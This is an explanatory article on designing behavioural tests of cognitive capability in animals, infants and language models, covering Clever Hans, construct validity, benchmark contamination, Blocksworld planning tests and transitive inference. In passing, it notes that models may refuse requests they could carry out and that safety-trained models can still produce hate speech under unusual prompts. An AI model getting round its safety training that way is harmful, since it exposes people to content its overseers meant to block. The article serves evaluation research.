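# Behavioural tests of cognitive capability: how to design them and what they show

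## What a behavioural test of a capability is

A behavioural test of a cognitive capability is a procedure in which a researcher gives a system a task, records its responses and uses them to judge whether it can do something, such as count, plan or infer. The system can be an animal, an infant, an adult human or a computer program. A *capability* is something a system can do reliably across a stated range of tasks and conditions, regardless of how it does it internally. Most of the methods come from comparative psychology, which studies animals, and developmental psychology, which studies children. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted them because high scores on AI tests have often overstated what a system can do, and low scores can understate it.

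### Clever Hans

The best-known misleading score is that of Hans, a horse in Berlin who in 1904 seemed to add, read, spell, tell the time and name musical notes, answering by tapping a hoof. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, recounts that observers at first suspected a hoax by his owner and trainer, Wilhelm von Osten. Hans then answered correctly with von Osten absent, and many scientists came to believe in the ability.

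The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tried a different check, arranging some trials so that the questioner knew the right answer and others so that nobody present did. In *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911), Pfungst reports that Hans read numerals correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when no one did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans tapped the right total in 3 of 31 trials. When the two men repeated the problems knowing the answers, Hans got 29 of 31 right.

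Hans was evidently getting the answers from the people around him, and Pfungst then found out how. When Hans wore large blinders, he answered 89% of questions correctly if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward and Hans stopped. The questioners did this without meaning to.

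Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions spoken only inwardly. He tested this by trying to block the sound, for example by closing his own nose and mouth or covering the horse's ears. In 20 trials with the sound supposedly blocked, 95% of the answers were wrong. In 28 trials where he thought some sound got through, all the answers were right. Pfungst repeated both kinds of trial, and Hans gave correct answers even when the sound was supposedly blocked. Hans did equally well when Pfungst did not even think the question. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion, since a questioner who expects the horse to fail presumably moves differently.

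Watching the questioner's head is a *rival strategy*, a way of passing a test without using the capability under test. Pfungst's trials without a knowing questioner are a *control condition*, a version of the task on which the capability and a rival strategy predict different behaviour. A horse that can add will still answer correctly when the questioner doesn't know the answer, but a horse that watches heads will fail. Sending von Osten away could not show which the horse was doing, because any questioner who knew the answer supplied the cue. Ordinary behaviour raises the same problem. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation* gives the example of a toddler who, after the Covid pandemic, treated any box-shaped object as a hand-sanitizer dispenser. In front of a real dispenser, that child behaves just like one who knows what dispensers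 are.

### Three claims that a good score invites

Suppose that a system does well on a test of arithmetic. People tend to draw three conclusions, often in one breath:

- The system passed this test.
- The system has the capability, so it will also do well on other arithmetic, under other conditions.
- The system understands arithmetic, or is aware of what it is doing.

Hans did pass his tests, tapping the right numbers in public without any trickery by his owner. But he lacked the capability that his answers were taken to show, and Pfungst could demonstrate this without taking any view on what a horse experiences.

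Reports on AI regularly treat passing a test of a capability as having the capability. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Mitchell objected to a headline in *Nature* that rested on tests with labels such as "Reading Comprehension" and "Visual Commonsense Reasoning". She pointed out that beating people on a test named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability. People often go further and infer understanding. Science News, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes industry leaders who treat good performance on trained tasks as a sign of understanding.

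Behavioural tests of capability are meant to test *functional claims*, which are about what a system can do under stated conditions, not whether it understands or experiences anything. Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour could ever settle if a system understands, but a tester can learn whether a program will add correctly in future without resolving that dispute.

Alan Turing did something similar at the beginning of AI research. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he took up the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define its words. He argued that if common usage fixed their meaning, we would have to answer the question with an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game. In its first version, an interrogator questions a man and a woman, known to him only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. Turing asked whether the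 interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

Turing's game judges a machine by its behaviour, but it is a poor test of any particular capability. A program could fool the interrogator and be unable to plan, while an excellent planner might give itself away through an unrelated oddity. AI researchers largely abandoned the game as a formal test years ago, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge research centre about a new article in *Science*. The article argues that the habit of measuring AI by its likeness to humans has persisted.

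### Language models, items and benchmarks

Many of the systems researchers now test are *language models*, programs that take in text and produce text. Developers train such a model on a very large body of writing, its *training data*, by having it predict the next word or fragment of a word. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A *prompt* is the text or other input that gives the model a task. An *item* is one question or task in a test, and a *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. During a test the model usually runs inside a *harness*, software that controls what input it receives, what information it keeps and what actions it can take.

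In an April thread, the developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023) matched these terms to the parts of an experiment on people. One response from a model corresponds to one measurement of one person, and the prompt to the instructions. He noted that it would be odd to stop a stranger in the street, ask them one computer science problem and declare from the answer what people can or cannot compute. He complained that claims about language models often rested on a single screenshot.

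The problem with Hans recurs in a text benchmark, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2012 to test everyday knowledge about the world. A typical item is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." The system has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy, and the designers thought a system would need knowledge of objects and containers to get both versions right. By 2020 language models scored above 90%.

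In *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, the cognitive scientist Anna Ivanova (2023) describes how some items turned out to be solvable by word association. In a sentence about a racecar and a school bus where one of them "was going so fast", a model can pick the right answer because "fast" appears with "racecar" in so much text. The designers had warned against such items, but more than 10% of the original set had this flaw. Yanai Elazar and colleagues then ran a control in which they deleted the trophy and the suitcase from the sentence, or deleted its whole first half, leaving too little information to work out the answer. The models still chose correctly more often than chance.

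Pfungst removed the cue that the rival strategy needed, and the score collapsed, whereas Elazar's group removed the information that the capability needed, and the score stayed above chance. Both results count against the claim about capability, but the Winograd result is weaker evidence because above-chance guessing on the altered sentences accounts for only part of a 90% score.

The Winograd items also illustrate *contamination*, the presence of test items, or close copies, in a system's training data. The original set has fewer than 300 items, all now online. A tester might respond with a *renamed variant*, an item with the same logical structure as the original but different names or symbols. Ivanova warns that swapping "trophy" for "prize" may be too small a change, because a model can still associate the new sentence with the famous one.

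### Construct validity

The Winograd benchmark turned out to lack *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychologists' work on personality and ability tests in the early 1950s, and its classic treatment is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as an attribute that the tester supposes people have and assumes their test performance reflects. Statements about a construct take the form "people with this attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with a certain probability".

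Some uses of a test don't need a construct. An employer who finds that a block puzzle predicts good work can use the puzzle without needing to know why. Construct validity matters when a tester wants to measure a quality that no single outcome can define, as is usually the case with planning, inference or abstraction.

Cronbach and Meehl give an imaginary example in which scores on test X correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider alternatives, such as that it measures academic ambition. So the tester collects more evidence. X correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at .68 with an established anxiety scale, and at .55 with how badly people think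 while receiving painful shocks. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, though it should if it measured ambition. No single correlation proves that X measures anxiety, but together they support that interpretation, because X correlates with the measures that the theory of anxiety predicts and not with the others.

They add that a good test can become more trusted than the judgments that first supported it. People accepted the thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. It then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory that explained why it worked. The same could happen with tests of AI, which usually start from somebody's impression that a system reasons well.

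Evidence of this kind holds only for the population it was collected from. An exam that measures reasoning in people, who cannot memorise a library, may measure something else in a program trained on one. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, conclude that human test scores should not count as evidence of human-like traits in language models, and call for tests designed for AI. Their objection is to borrowed questionnaires and exams, and it applies less to borrowed experimental methods, because those methods are designed to find out whether a test works on an unfamiliar subject.

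### Methods from animals and infants

Psychologists can ask an adult how they solved a problem, but not a crow or a six-month-old, so they have had to design experiments that distinguish between explanations by behaviour alone. Unlike them, a language model will fluently explain how it reached an answer. But its training data contain many accounts of how people reason, so it could produce a plausible explanation whatever process led to its answer.

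Infant research also shows how long it can take to separate competing explanations of a behaviour. In a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, which Mitchell uses as a case study, babies watched a wooden circle with googly eyes fail to climb a hill. A triangle then pushed it up, or a square pushed it down. Offered both shapes, nearly all the babies reached for the helper, and the experimenters concluded that infants prefer those who help. In 2012 a group led by Damian Scarf noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill after being helped but never bounced after being hindered. The original study had controlled for other differences, such as upward versus downward motion, but not for the bounce. When Scarf's group changed which scenes included the bounce, babies tended to choose whichever shape went with it, and when the circle bounced in both scenes, they split evenly. Hamlin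 replied in 2015 that small changes in Scarf's scenes could have hidden the circle's goal from the babies. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

Tests miss a capability that is present just as often. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, describe a task for dogs in which an experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container out of the dog's sight, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs search badly, and early researchers concluded that they cannot keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracts them, and other tasks indicate that they do have the ability. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, what a system does on a given occasion, from *competence*, what it can do when nothing unrelated interferes.

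Voudouris and colleagues give a parallel example from language models, which process text in chunks called tokens and may split a long number at awkward places. In experiments from 2024, forcing models to chunk digits from right to left greatly improved their arithmetic, so much of the apparent inability had come from the format. The dog and the arithmetic example both show the need for *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a system's best performance before concluding that it lacks a capability.

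In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, Frank (2023) was among the first to propose that AI researchers take their methods from developmental psychology. In a thread, he sets a practical minimum: dozens of items and dozens of responses, more than one prompt, an argument that the task measures the construct, and a control condition. Ivanova makes 14 recommendations, published in a journal version in 2025, which include giving models and people the same instructions, recording the test date in case the developer updates the model, and checking any scoring done by another AI against human scoring. She explicitly leaves aside whether it is appropriate to attribute mental capacities to machines.

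Mitchell (2025), in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, brought the case to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, as an invited talk. She has since published it in *AI Magazine* as *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026). Her principles are:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other things. A monkey's broad "smile" expresses terror.
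2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and design control experiments for alternative strategies.
3. Vary the items in new ways, to see whether performance holds up and generalises.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Consider performance as against competence. A baby who does not search for a covered toy may know that it is there and be unable to coordinate the search.
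6. Analyse failures, and publish negative results. If a model scores 88%, the other 12% may be the informative part.

Mitchell considers the principle about control experiments perhaps the most important, and says that AI researchers largely ignore it. The list is more advice on attitude than a procedure. It has no rule for how many variations are enough or when a tester can stop looking for rival strategies, and the 17 years between the first helper experiment and its large replication suggest that no general rule exists.

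### The order of work

Testing a capability involves five steps, all of which appear in Pfungst's work with the horse Hans. The tester first defines the capability as a functional claim. For Hans, the claim is that, given two numbers, he taps their sum no matter who asks or what that person knows. Next, the tester looks for other strategies that could produce the same answers and builds control conditions to exclude them. For a language model, this includes keeping the test items out of its training data.

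The next step is to administer the test, and small details can decide the result. Pfungst's large blinders measured 15 by 15 centimetres. Von Osten had at first allowed only smaller ones, and Hans strained to see past them, so in 39 of 108 trials nobody could say whether he had seen the questioner. The scorer then has to decide how to count these doubtful trials. Hans was right in 24% of the trials in which he had not seen the questioner and in 72% of the doubtful ones. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which raises the unseen score to about 53% and makes it look as if the horse could manage without visual cues.

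Finally, the tester interprets the results by stating which functional claim they support as a whole. The results for Hans showed that he could detect head movements that people did not notice they were making, but that he could not add.

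## Defining a capability so that behaviour can show it

Pfungst tested whether Hans could add, which was easy to define because everyone agrees what the sum of two numbers is. People agree much less about what counts as planning, so a tester has to choose a definition first, and different definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

An *operational definition* describes a capability by what a tester gives a system and what the system must then do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds on it if his verdict is correct. The tester must also fix the background conditions, such as the lighting and how long Kevin may look. For a language model, the prompt is an important condition,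 because a tester can turn one query, such as the numbers 23 and 34, into many differently worded questions.

A single success or failure is weak evidence of whether a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. It has some chance of producing any answer, including a correct proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. To exclude lucky guesses, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as one a model can do only if the model's probability of success reaches a set minimum. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model can fail an item because the wording is ambiguous or the scoring software misreads the answer.

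The definition therefore needs a range of cases. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a capability to the fragility of a glass, which engineers measure by finding the force at which it breaks. A tester can likewise hold the system fixed, vary something that should make the task harder, such as the number of digits in a sum, and record how the probability of success changes. Voudouris and colleagues write this probability as p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π the features of the situation and θ the properties of the system. The tester has to measure π independently of the system's results, because calling an item hard only because the system failed it would not explain the failure. Nobody yet has a good theory of which features make problems hard for language models, so each choice of features is a hypothesis.

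### Three definitions of planning

A standard setting for planning tests is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time between stacks and a table. The hand can only lift a block that has nothing on top of it. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, used it to build eight separate tests of planning and related reasoning for language models. Suppose that a tester takes planning to mean producing a valid sequence of actions. A full definition might then read:

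- **Input:** the rules, a starting arrangement and a goal.
- **Required output:** a list of steps, each of them legal when its turn comes, that ends with the goal achieved.
- **Range:** random arrangements of three to twelve blocks.
- **Conditions:** one worked example in the prompt, and no outside planning software.
- **Result that counts against it:** a success rate below 90% at any number of blocks, after the tester has tried several prompts.

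The numbers are arbitrary, but the tester should choose them before seeing any results. The test must also require a whole plan, since a single illegal step can make the rest useless. *PlanningBench* (2026) likewise distinguishes an executable plan from one that only satisfies isolated requirements.

In one PlanBench item, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4, a model from 2023, moved the yellow block to the table, moved the red block to the table, and then put the orange block on the red one. The plan is valid, but the red block could have stayed where it was, so GPT-4 used six steps where four were enough.

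Putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up produces exactly this plan. This simple recipe gives a valid plan for any ordinary Blocksworld problem without comparing alternative courses of action. A single plan cannot show that GPT-4 was following the recipe, but a system that did would get full marks.

If planning means choosing early steps in view of later ones, the tester needs a stricter success condition. Another PlanBench test gives each action a cost and accepts only a plan with the lowest total cost. The recipe would fail the item above under this condition, but it would still pass some others. In one such item, the orange block sits on the red one, the blue block stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on orange. The recipe happens to solve this in six steps, the fewest possible. A system that pursues one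 part of the goal at a time may need ten, because it puts blue on orange immediately and then has to dismantle the stack to free the red block. AI researchers have known this problem since the 1970s as the Sussman anomaly. A test of looking ahead should include items like this one as well as items that the recipe fails.

Planning can also mean revising a plan when the world changes. In the first problem, suppose the system puts the yellow block on the table and someone immediately moves it onto the red one. The old plan no longer works, because the red block is covered. A system that writes excellent plans from scratch might still follow the old one, and only a test with an interruption would reveal this.

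The wording of the interruption also affects what the item tests. If the prompt describes the new arrangement in full, the item is just another planning problem with a different start. The replanning prompt in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) instead contains the original problem, the steps so far, and an instruction to continue from the step that failed, so the model has to work out the current situation itself.

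A system can also be better at revising plans than at making them. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared the plans of programs that use language models to carry out tasks on websites, before and after the programs had explored the site. For plans in ordinary language, the share that perfectly matched human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% after revision. Yet the programs completed substantially more of their subgoals with the revised plans. Whether revision appears to help therefore depends on whether the tester defines success as matching a human plan or as completing subgoals.

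### What a system would do if it tried

Counting successes, even over a wide range of cases, can mislead when a different strategy would produce the same answers. Kevin might seem to detect forged vases when he is only picking out worn ones, if the forgeries in the collection happen to be worn. A language model told to answer 57 to everything will correctly answer "What is 23 + 34?" Failures can also mislead, because a model may refuse a request it could easily carry out.

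Harding and Sharadin deal with both problems by defining a capability conditionally, as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions in which, reliably across queries, the model's output succeeds if the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

They need an observable stand-in for trying because they don't claim that models have intentions. They propose that the output should change when the tester alters something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the alteration is irrelevant. A model that is trying to add will change its answer when 23 becomes 24 but not when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model told to say 57 fails the first check. The tester discards outputs that are not attempts and looks for reliable success among the rest.

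A model trained not to write hate speech can often still produce it under an unusual prompt. On Harding and Sharadin's view, this is because safety training has mostly left the capability intact and changed how often the model tries to use it. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish capabilities, which show in how behaviour varies with difficulty, from propensities, which show in how it varies with incentives.

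Philosophers have long objected to conditional definitions of ability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes two objections. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses still has the ability to make it. Requiring reliable success, instead of success every time, answers this objection. Keith Lehrer's example from 1968 is harder to answer. A man has such a pathological aversion to red sweets that he cannot touch one, although he would take one if he chose to. The conditional is true of him, but he lacks the ability to take one.

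Harding and Sharadin accept that a model could be in the same position if training stopped it from ever attempting hate speech under any prompt. One fix is to require that the model could produce the behaviour by trying some action that is "practically available" to it. According to the encyclopedia, availability is itself a kind of ability, so the definition is incomplete. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by how probable the relevant outputs are, which avoids defining ability in terms of ability, but someone must still choose a cut-off.

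For testers, the bigger difficulty is deciding which outputs are attempts. A model that multiplies the two numbers will also change its answer when 23 becomes 24 and keep it when only the phrasing changes. Harding and Sharadin respond, in effect, by adding control conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves almost no irrelevant changes to use in the second check.

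Testers may also protect a favoured claim by dismissing failures as non-attempts. Harding and Sharadin want testers to register the test for trying in advance, and they treat the evidence as weaker the more outputs testers discard. Reporting the success rate with and without the discarded outputs would show how much discarding them changes the result.

The word "trying" can mislead. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme against their users, objects to describing model outputs in terms of beliefs and desires. It compares the outputs to an actor's lines, since a character's willingness to betray friends reveals little about the actor. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Harding and Sharadin's stand-in for trying, because it concerns only how outputs vary with inputs.

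### How benchmarks define what they measure

Most published benchmarks fall short of this standard. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of the phenomenon they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition.

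Designers relied entirely on readily accessible data in 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly in another 27.0%. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined set of possible tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not tell a real difference between two models from noise. About half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity.

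These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, and measure any components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, controlling for unrelated demands such as a strict answer format.
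3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some items private.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics, but its designers also present it as a probe of reasoning, and the problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic too. Bean and colleagues suggest letting a model answer with an expression that the scoring software calculates, so that a slip in arithmetic doesn't count as a failure of reasoning.

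### Human tests and lists of human abilities

Designers of AI benchmarks often borrow exams written for people. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with on paper. Bean and colleagues warn that a high score on it would not predict how well a model performs with larger numbers, which language models handled poorly at the time. Human exams also seldom repeat a question in different words, although rewording can change a model's answer.

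Access to tools can change what a test measures. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal on artificial general intelligence, gives the example of questions about historical events. These questions test memory in a person sitting in an exam room, but they test searching in a system that can search the internet.

Human tests also rely on abilities that tend to occur together in people. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three models from late 2025 to build a web application with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models could program a board with draggable pieces, but they often set up impossible positions, and none did the whole task reliably. A novice programmer might struggle with the board but would at least check the puzzles. Mineault and colleagues expect later models not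 to have this fault, but the result still shows why a tester cannot assume that a machine with one skill has the others that usually come with it in people.

Recent lists of cognitive abilities are meant to make such gaps visible. Burnell and colleagues name ten: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. They want developers to test all ten with private test items and compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They find large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

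Mineault and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when launching models in late 2025. They used GPT-5.2 to sort the benchmarks by the abilities each was designed to probe. Nearly all went no further than abilities on which AI has made partial progress, such as planning and logical reasoning. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires working out unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which involves cooperating with customers. The sorting may overstate what the benchmarks cover, because it was based on what each was meant to probe.

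The lists depend on theories of human ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces a list that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025 to a standard taxonomy of human intelligence, minus six physical and sensory domains. That list counts processing speed as an ability, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their list of ten because it depends partly on hardware.

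A capability on a list still needs an operational definition. Burnell and colleagues put planning under executive functions and describe it as formulating sequences of future actions to achieve specific goals. GPT-4's six-step plan fits that description, but a tester would still have to decide whether the wasted steps count against it.

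## Ruling out other ways to pass, with inference as the example

To expose the simple Blocksworld recipe, testers needed an item on which it produces a different plan than foresight would. Testers can search for such items systematically. They list the strategies that could pass the test without the capability, work out how each would behave, then design and run a control condition in which a system with the capability would behave differently.

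Researchers who study animals routinely rule out other ways to pass a test, and in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) urge AI researchers to do the same. One of their examples is a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees saw a picture and, after a short delay, had to pick the same picture from several. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further control conditions showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to pick in which situation, rather than comparing the pictures. Memorising becomes harder as the number of pictures grows. In a 2008 experiment, pigeons memorised when they trained on a small set, such as 24 pictures, but learned the general rule of matching when they trained on larger sets of up to 768.

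Rane and colleagues propose five principles:

1. Design control conditions with an adversarial attitude.
2. Check that results survive changes to the stimuli.
3. Study the kinds of failure as well as their number.
4. Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism.
5. Adapt the test to the subject, and note the subject's general limitations.

Taking an adversarial attitude can conflict with adapting the test to the subject. A control condition should be hard to pass with a rival strategy, but it must not become hard for a subject that has the capability.

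### How much a pass is worth

A tester can express both requirements as a *likelihood ratio*:

P(pass | capability) / P(pass | rival)

The ratio is the probability that a system with the capability passes, divided by the probability that a system using the rival strategy passes. A ratio of 1 means that the pass is no evidence either way.

Suppose an animal chooses between two pictures, B and D, ten times, and the tester counts eight or more choices of B as a pass. An animal with the capability, which picks B 90% of the time, passes with probability 0.93. An animal that picks at random passes with probability 0.055, so a pass is about 17 times as likely with the capability as with random choice. A tester who had thought random choice ten times as likely as the capability should, after a pass, think the capability more likely, at odds of 1.7 to 1.

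Now suppose a rival strategy picks B 80% of the time. It passes with probability 0.68, and the ratio falls to 1.4. If the rival picked B 90% of the time, the ratio would be exactly 1. The tester would then need a different task, because more trials would not help.

Failures have a likelihood ratio too. In the original set-up, a capable animal fails with probability 0.07 and one choosing at random fails with probability 0.945, so a failure is strong evidence against the capability. But suppose the control condition is so confusing that a capable animal fails 90% of the time. It then fails almost as often as the animal choosing at random, so a failure is only very weak evidence against the capability.

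The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo similarly argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that a claim passes a *severe test* only if the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. She rejects the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence, partly because a researcher who has seen the data can always invent a rival claim that predicts them perfectly. The ratio also compares a claim with only one rival at a time, whereas a claim about a capability can be false in ways that nobody has listed. A tester who uses the ratio should at least report it for the rival that best predicts the data.

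### Transitive inference in animals

*Transitive inference* is working out an untaught relation from taught ones. For example, if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Anna is taller than Carl. To test this without words, an experimenter gives an animal pairs of colours or smells and rewards it for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenter then offers B and D, which the animal has never seen together. An animal that has learned the order should choose B.

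Vasconcelos (2008), in *Transitive inference in non-human animals*, explains why the series needs at least five items. A always earns a reward and E never does, so an animal can choose correctly in any pair containing A or E from its experience of that item alone. In a five-item series, B and D form the only new pair without A or E.

The simplest rival strategy is to choose the item with the higher reward rate. If the experimenter shows each training pair 100 times, B and D each appear in 200 trials and are the right choice in 100 of them, a reward rate of 50%. An animal using this strategy should therefore have no preference between them.

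Value transfer theory, a more elaborate alternative, can explain why an animal prefers B to D even though both are rewarded equally often. As *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes it, an unrewarded item gains some value from the rewarded item beside it. B appears beside A, which is always rewarded, while D appears beside C, which is rewarded only half the time. Suppose an item gains a fifth of its neighbour's reward rate. B is then worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 and D is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The animal would pick B without having learned any order, so the standard test cannot distinguish inference from value transfer.

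Extra training on one pair can help distinguish a learned order from a preference based on reward value. If the experimenter adds 300 trials of D against E, D becomes the right choice in 400 of its 500 trials, or 80%. Adding the borrowed 0.1 gives D a value of 0.9, well above B's 0.7. The order of the items hasn't changed, so an animal that has learned it should still choose B over D. Changing the size of the rewards is another control, as the table shows.

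| Strategy | Equal training on all pairs | Many extra trials of D over E | Bigger rewards for later items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward record alone | No preference | D | D |
| Value borrowed from neighbours | B | D | D |
| Learned order | B | B | B |
| What animals did | B in most species tested | B (pigeons) | Mostly the earlier item (macaques) |

The psychologists Olga Lazareva and Edward Wasserman ran the control with extra trials on pigeons. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) report in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* that birds given hundreds of additional trials with D and E preferred B to D as consistently as birds trained equally on all pairs. Simulations of the reward-based models given the same training either fell to chance or strongly favoured D at first.

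Other experiments on pigeons point the same way. In *Effect of stimulus orderability and reinforcement history on transitive responding in pigeons*, Lazareva and Wasserman (2006) gave the birds a reward history that should have led them away from B, but they chose it anyway. In *Transitive inference in pigeons* (2012), the same researchers tried to measure the value of each item directly, for example by timing how long birds kept responding to it once rewards stopped. The measured values did not correlate with the birds' choices between B and D, before or after the extra trials. *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* reports that pigeons still preferred B after extra training on C and D, which should have increased the value D gained from being paired with C.

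Borrowed value may still play some part, because pigeons have also preferred B after training on pairs that form no consistent order but give B the better neighbour.

Jensen and colleagues adapted the control for three macaques and 33 students, using lists of seven items. Training began with F and G alone, so that F earned a reward almost every time. On the first trial that paired F with a new item, the monkeys chose F less than half the time. The students chose it about 80% of the time, as a reward-based account predicts, but corrected themselves within a few trials.

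The monkeys could have learned to prefer a new picture to the one from the opening block, so their results don't show that they reasoned better than the students. Each monkey had done between 20 and 76 sessions with a new list every time, and in every session the items introduced later beat F. The control itself made this rival strategy possible. The students did only one session, so they had no chance to learn it.

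The control in the table's last column avoids this problem. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019), in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, gave four macaques one drop of water for correctly choosing A, two for B, and so on up to six for F. During training, B earned two drops in one of its pairs and nothing in the other, so it averaged one drop, while D averaged two. D's neighbour C also averaged more than B's neighbour A. Anything that tracks reward, whether an item's own or borrowed from its neighbours, should therefore choose D over B. A standard learning algorithm that tracks only each item's expected reward never got above 60% correct, whatever its settings, even after almost 2,000 trials with all the pairs. The monkeys learned more slowly than when the rewards matched the order, but scored well above chance at the end.

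Vasconcelos concluded in 2008 that reward-based models explained the animal data better than reasoning did. The later experiments count against the models he favoured, although someone could still devise a better one. The evidence supports the functional claim that macaques can learn an order from neighbouring pairs and use it on new pairs, even when the rewards favour the wrong item. It doesn't show that monkeys deduce anything step by step, because a monkey that had gradually learned roughly where each picture belongs on a line would make the same choices.

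Some animals behave as the simplest rival explanation predicts. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) trained bees on five odours with sugar water. They held the bees in small tubes, which let them control every reward. All five groups, each of 40 to 44 bees, responded equally to B and D. Wasps in an earlier experiment had preferred B.

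Strategies also vary within a species, so a group average can mislead. A Drake University page on *relational learning* describes an experiment in which damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impaired choices only in pigeons that were not relying on reward values. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* found that a reward-based model alone could not explain some hens' choices.

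### The same test on language models

Rane and colleagues tested transitive inference in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the version of the paper submitted for review, the model was always right when they stated a short series in words and asked about B and D. It scored 97% on lists of seven animals in order of size. It could have done this by ignoring the list and using knowledge of animal sizes, so the researchers also tested it on random strings of characters and on lists with the animals in the wrong order, from smallest to biggest. GPT-4o scored 92% on the strings and 78% on the reversed animals. A model relying only on knowledge of animal sizes would have got every reversed pair wrong, so GPT-4o was evidently using the list, although its prior knowledge seems to have interfered.

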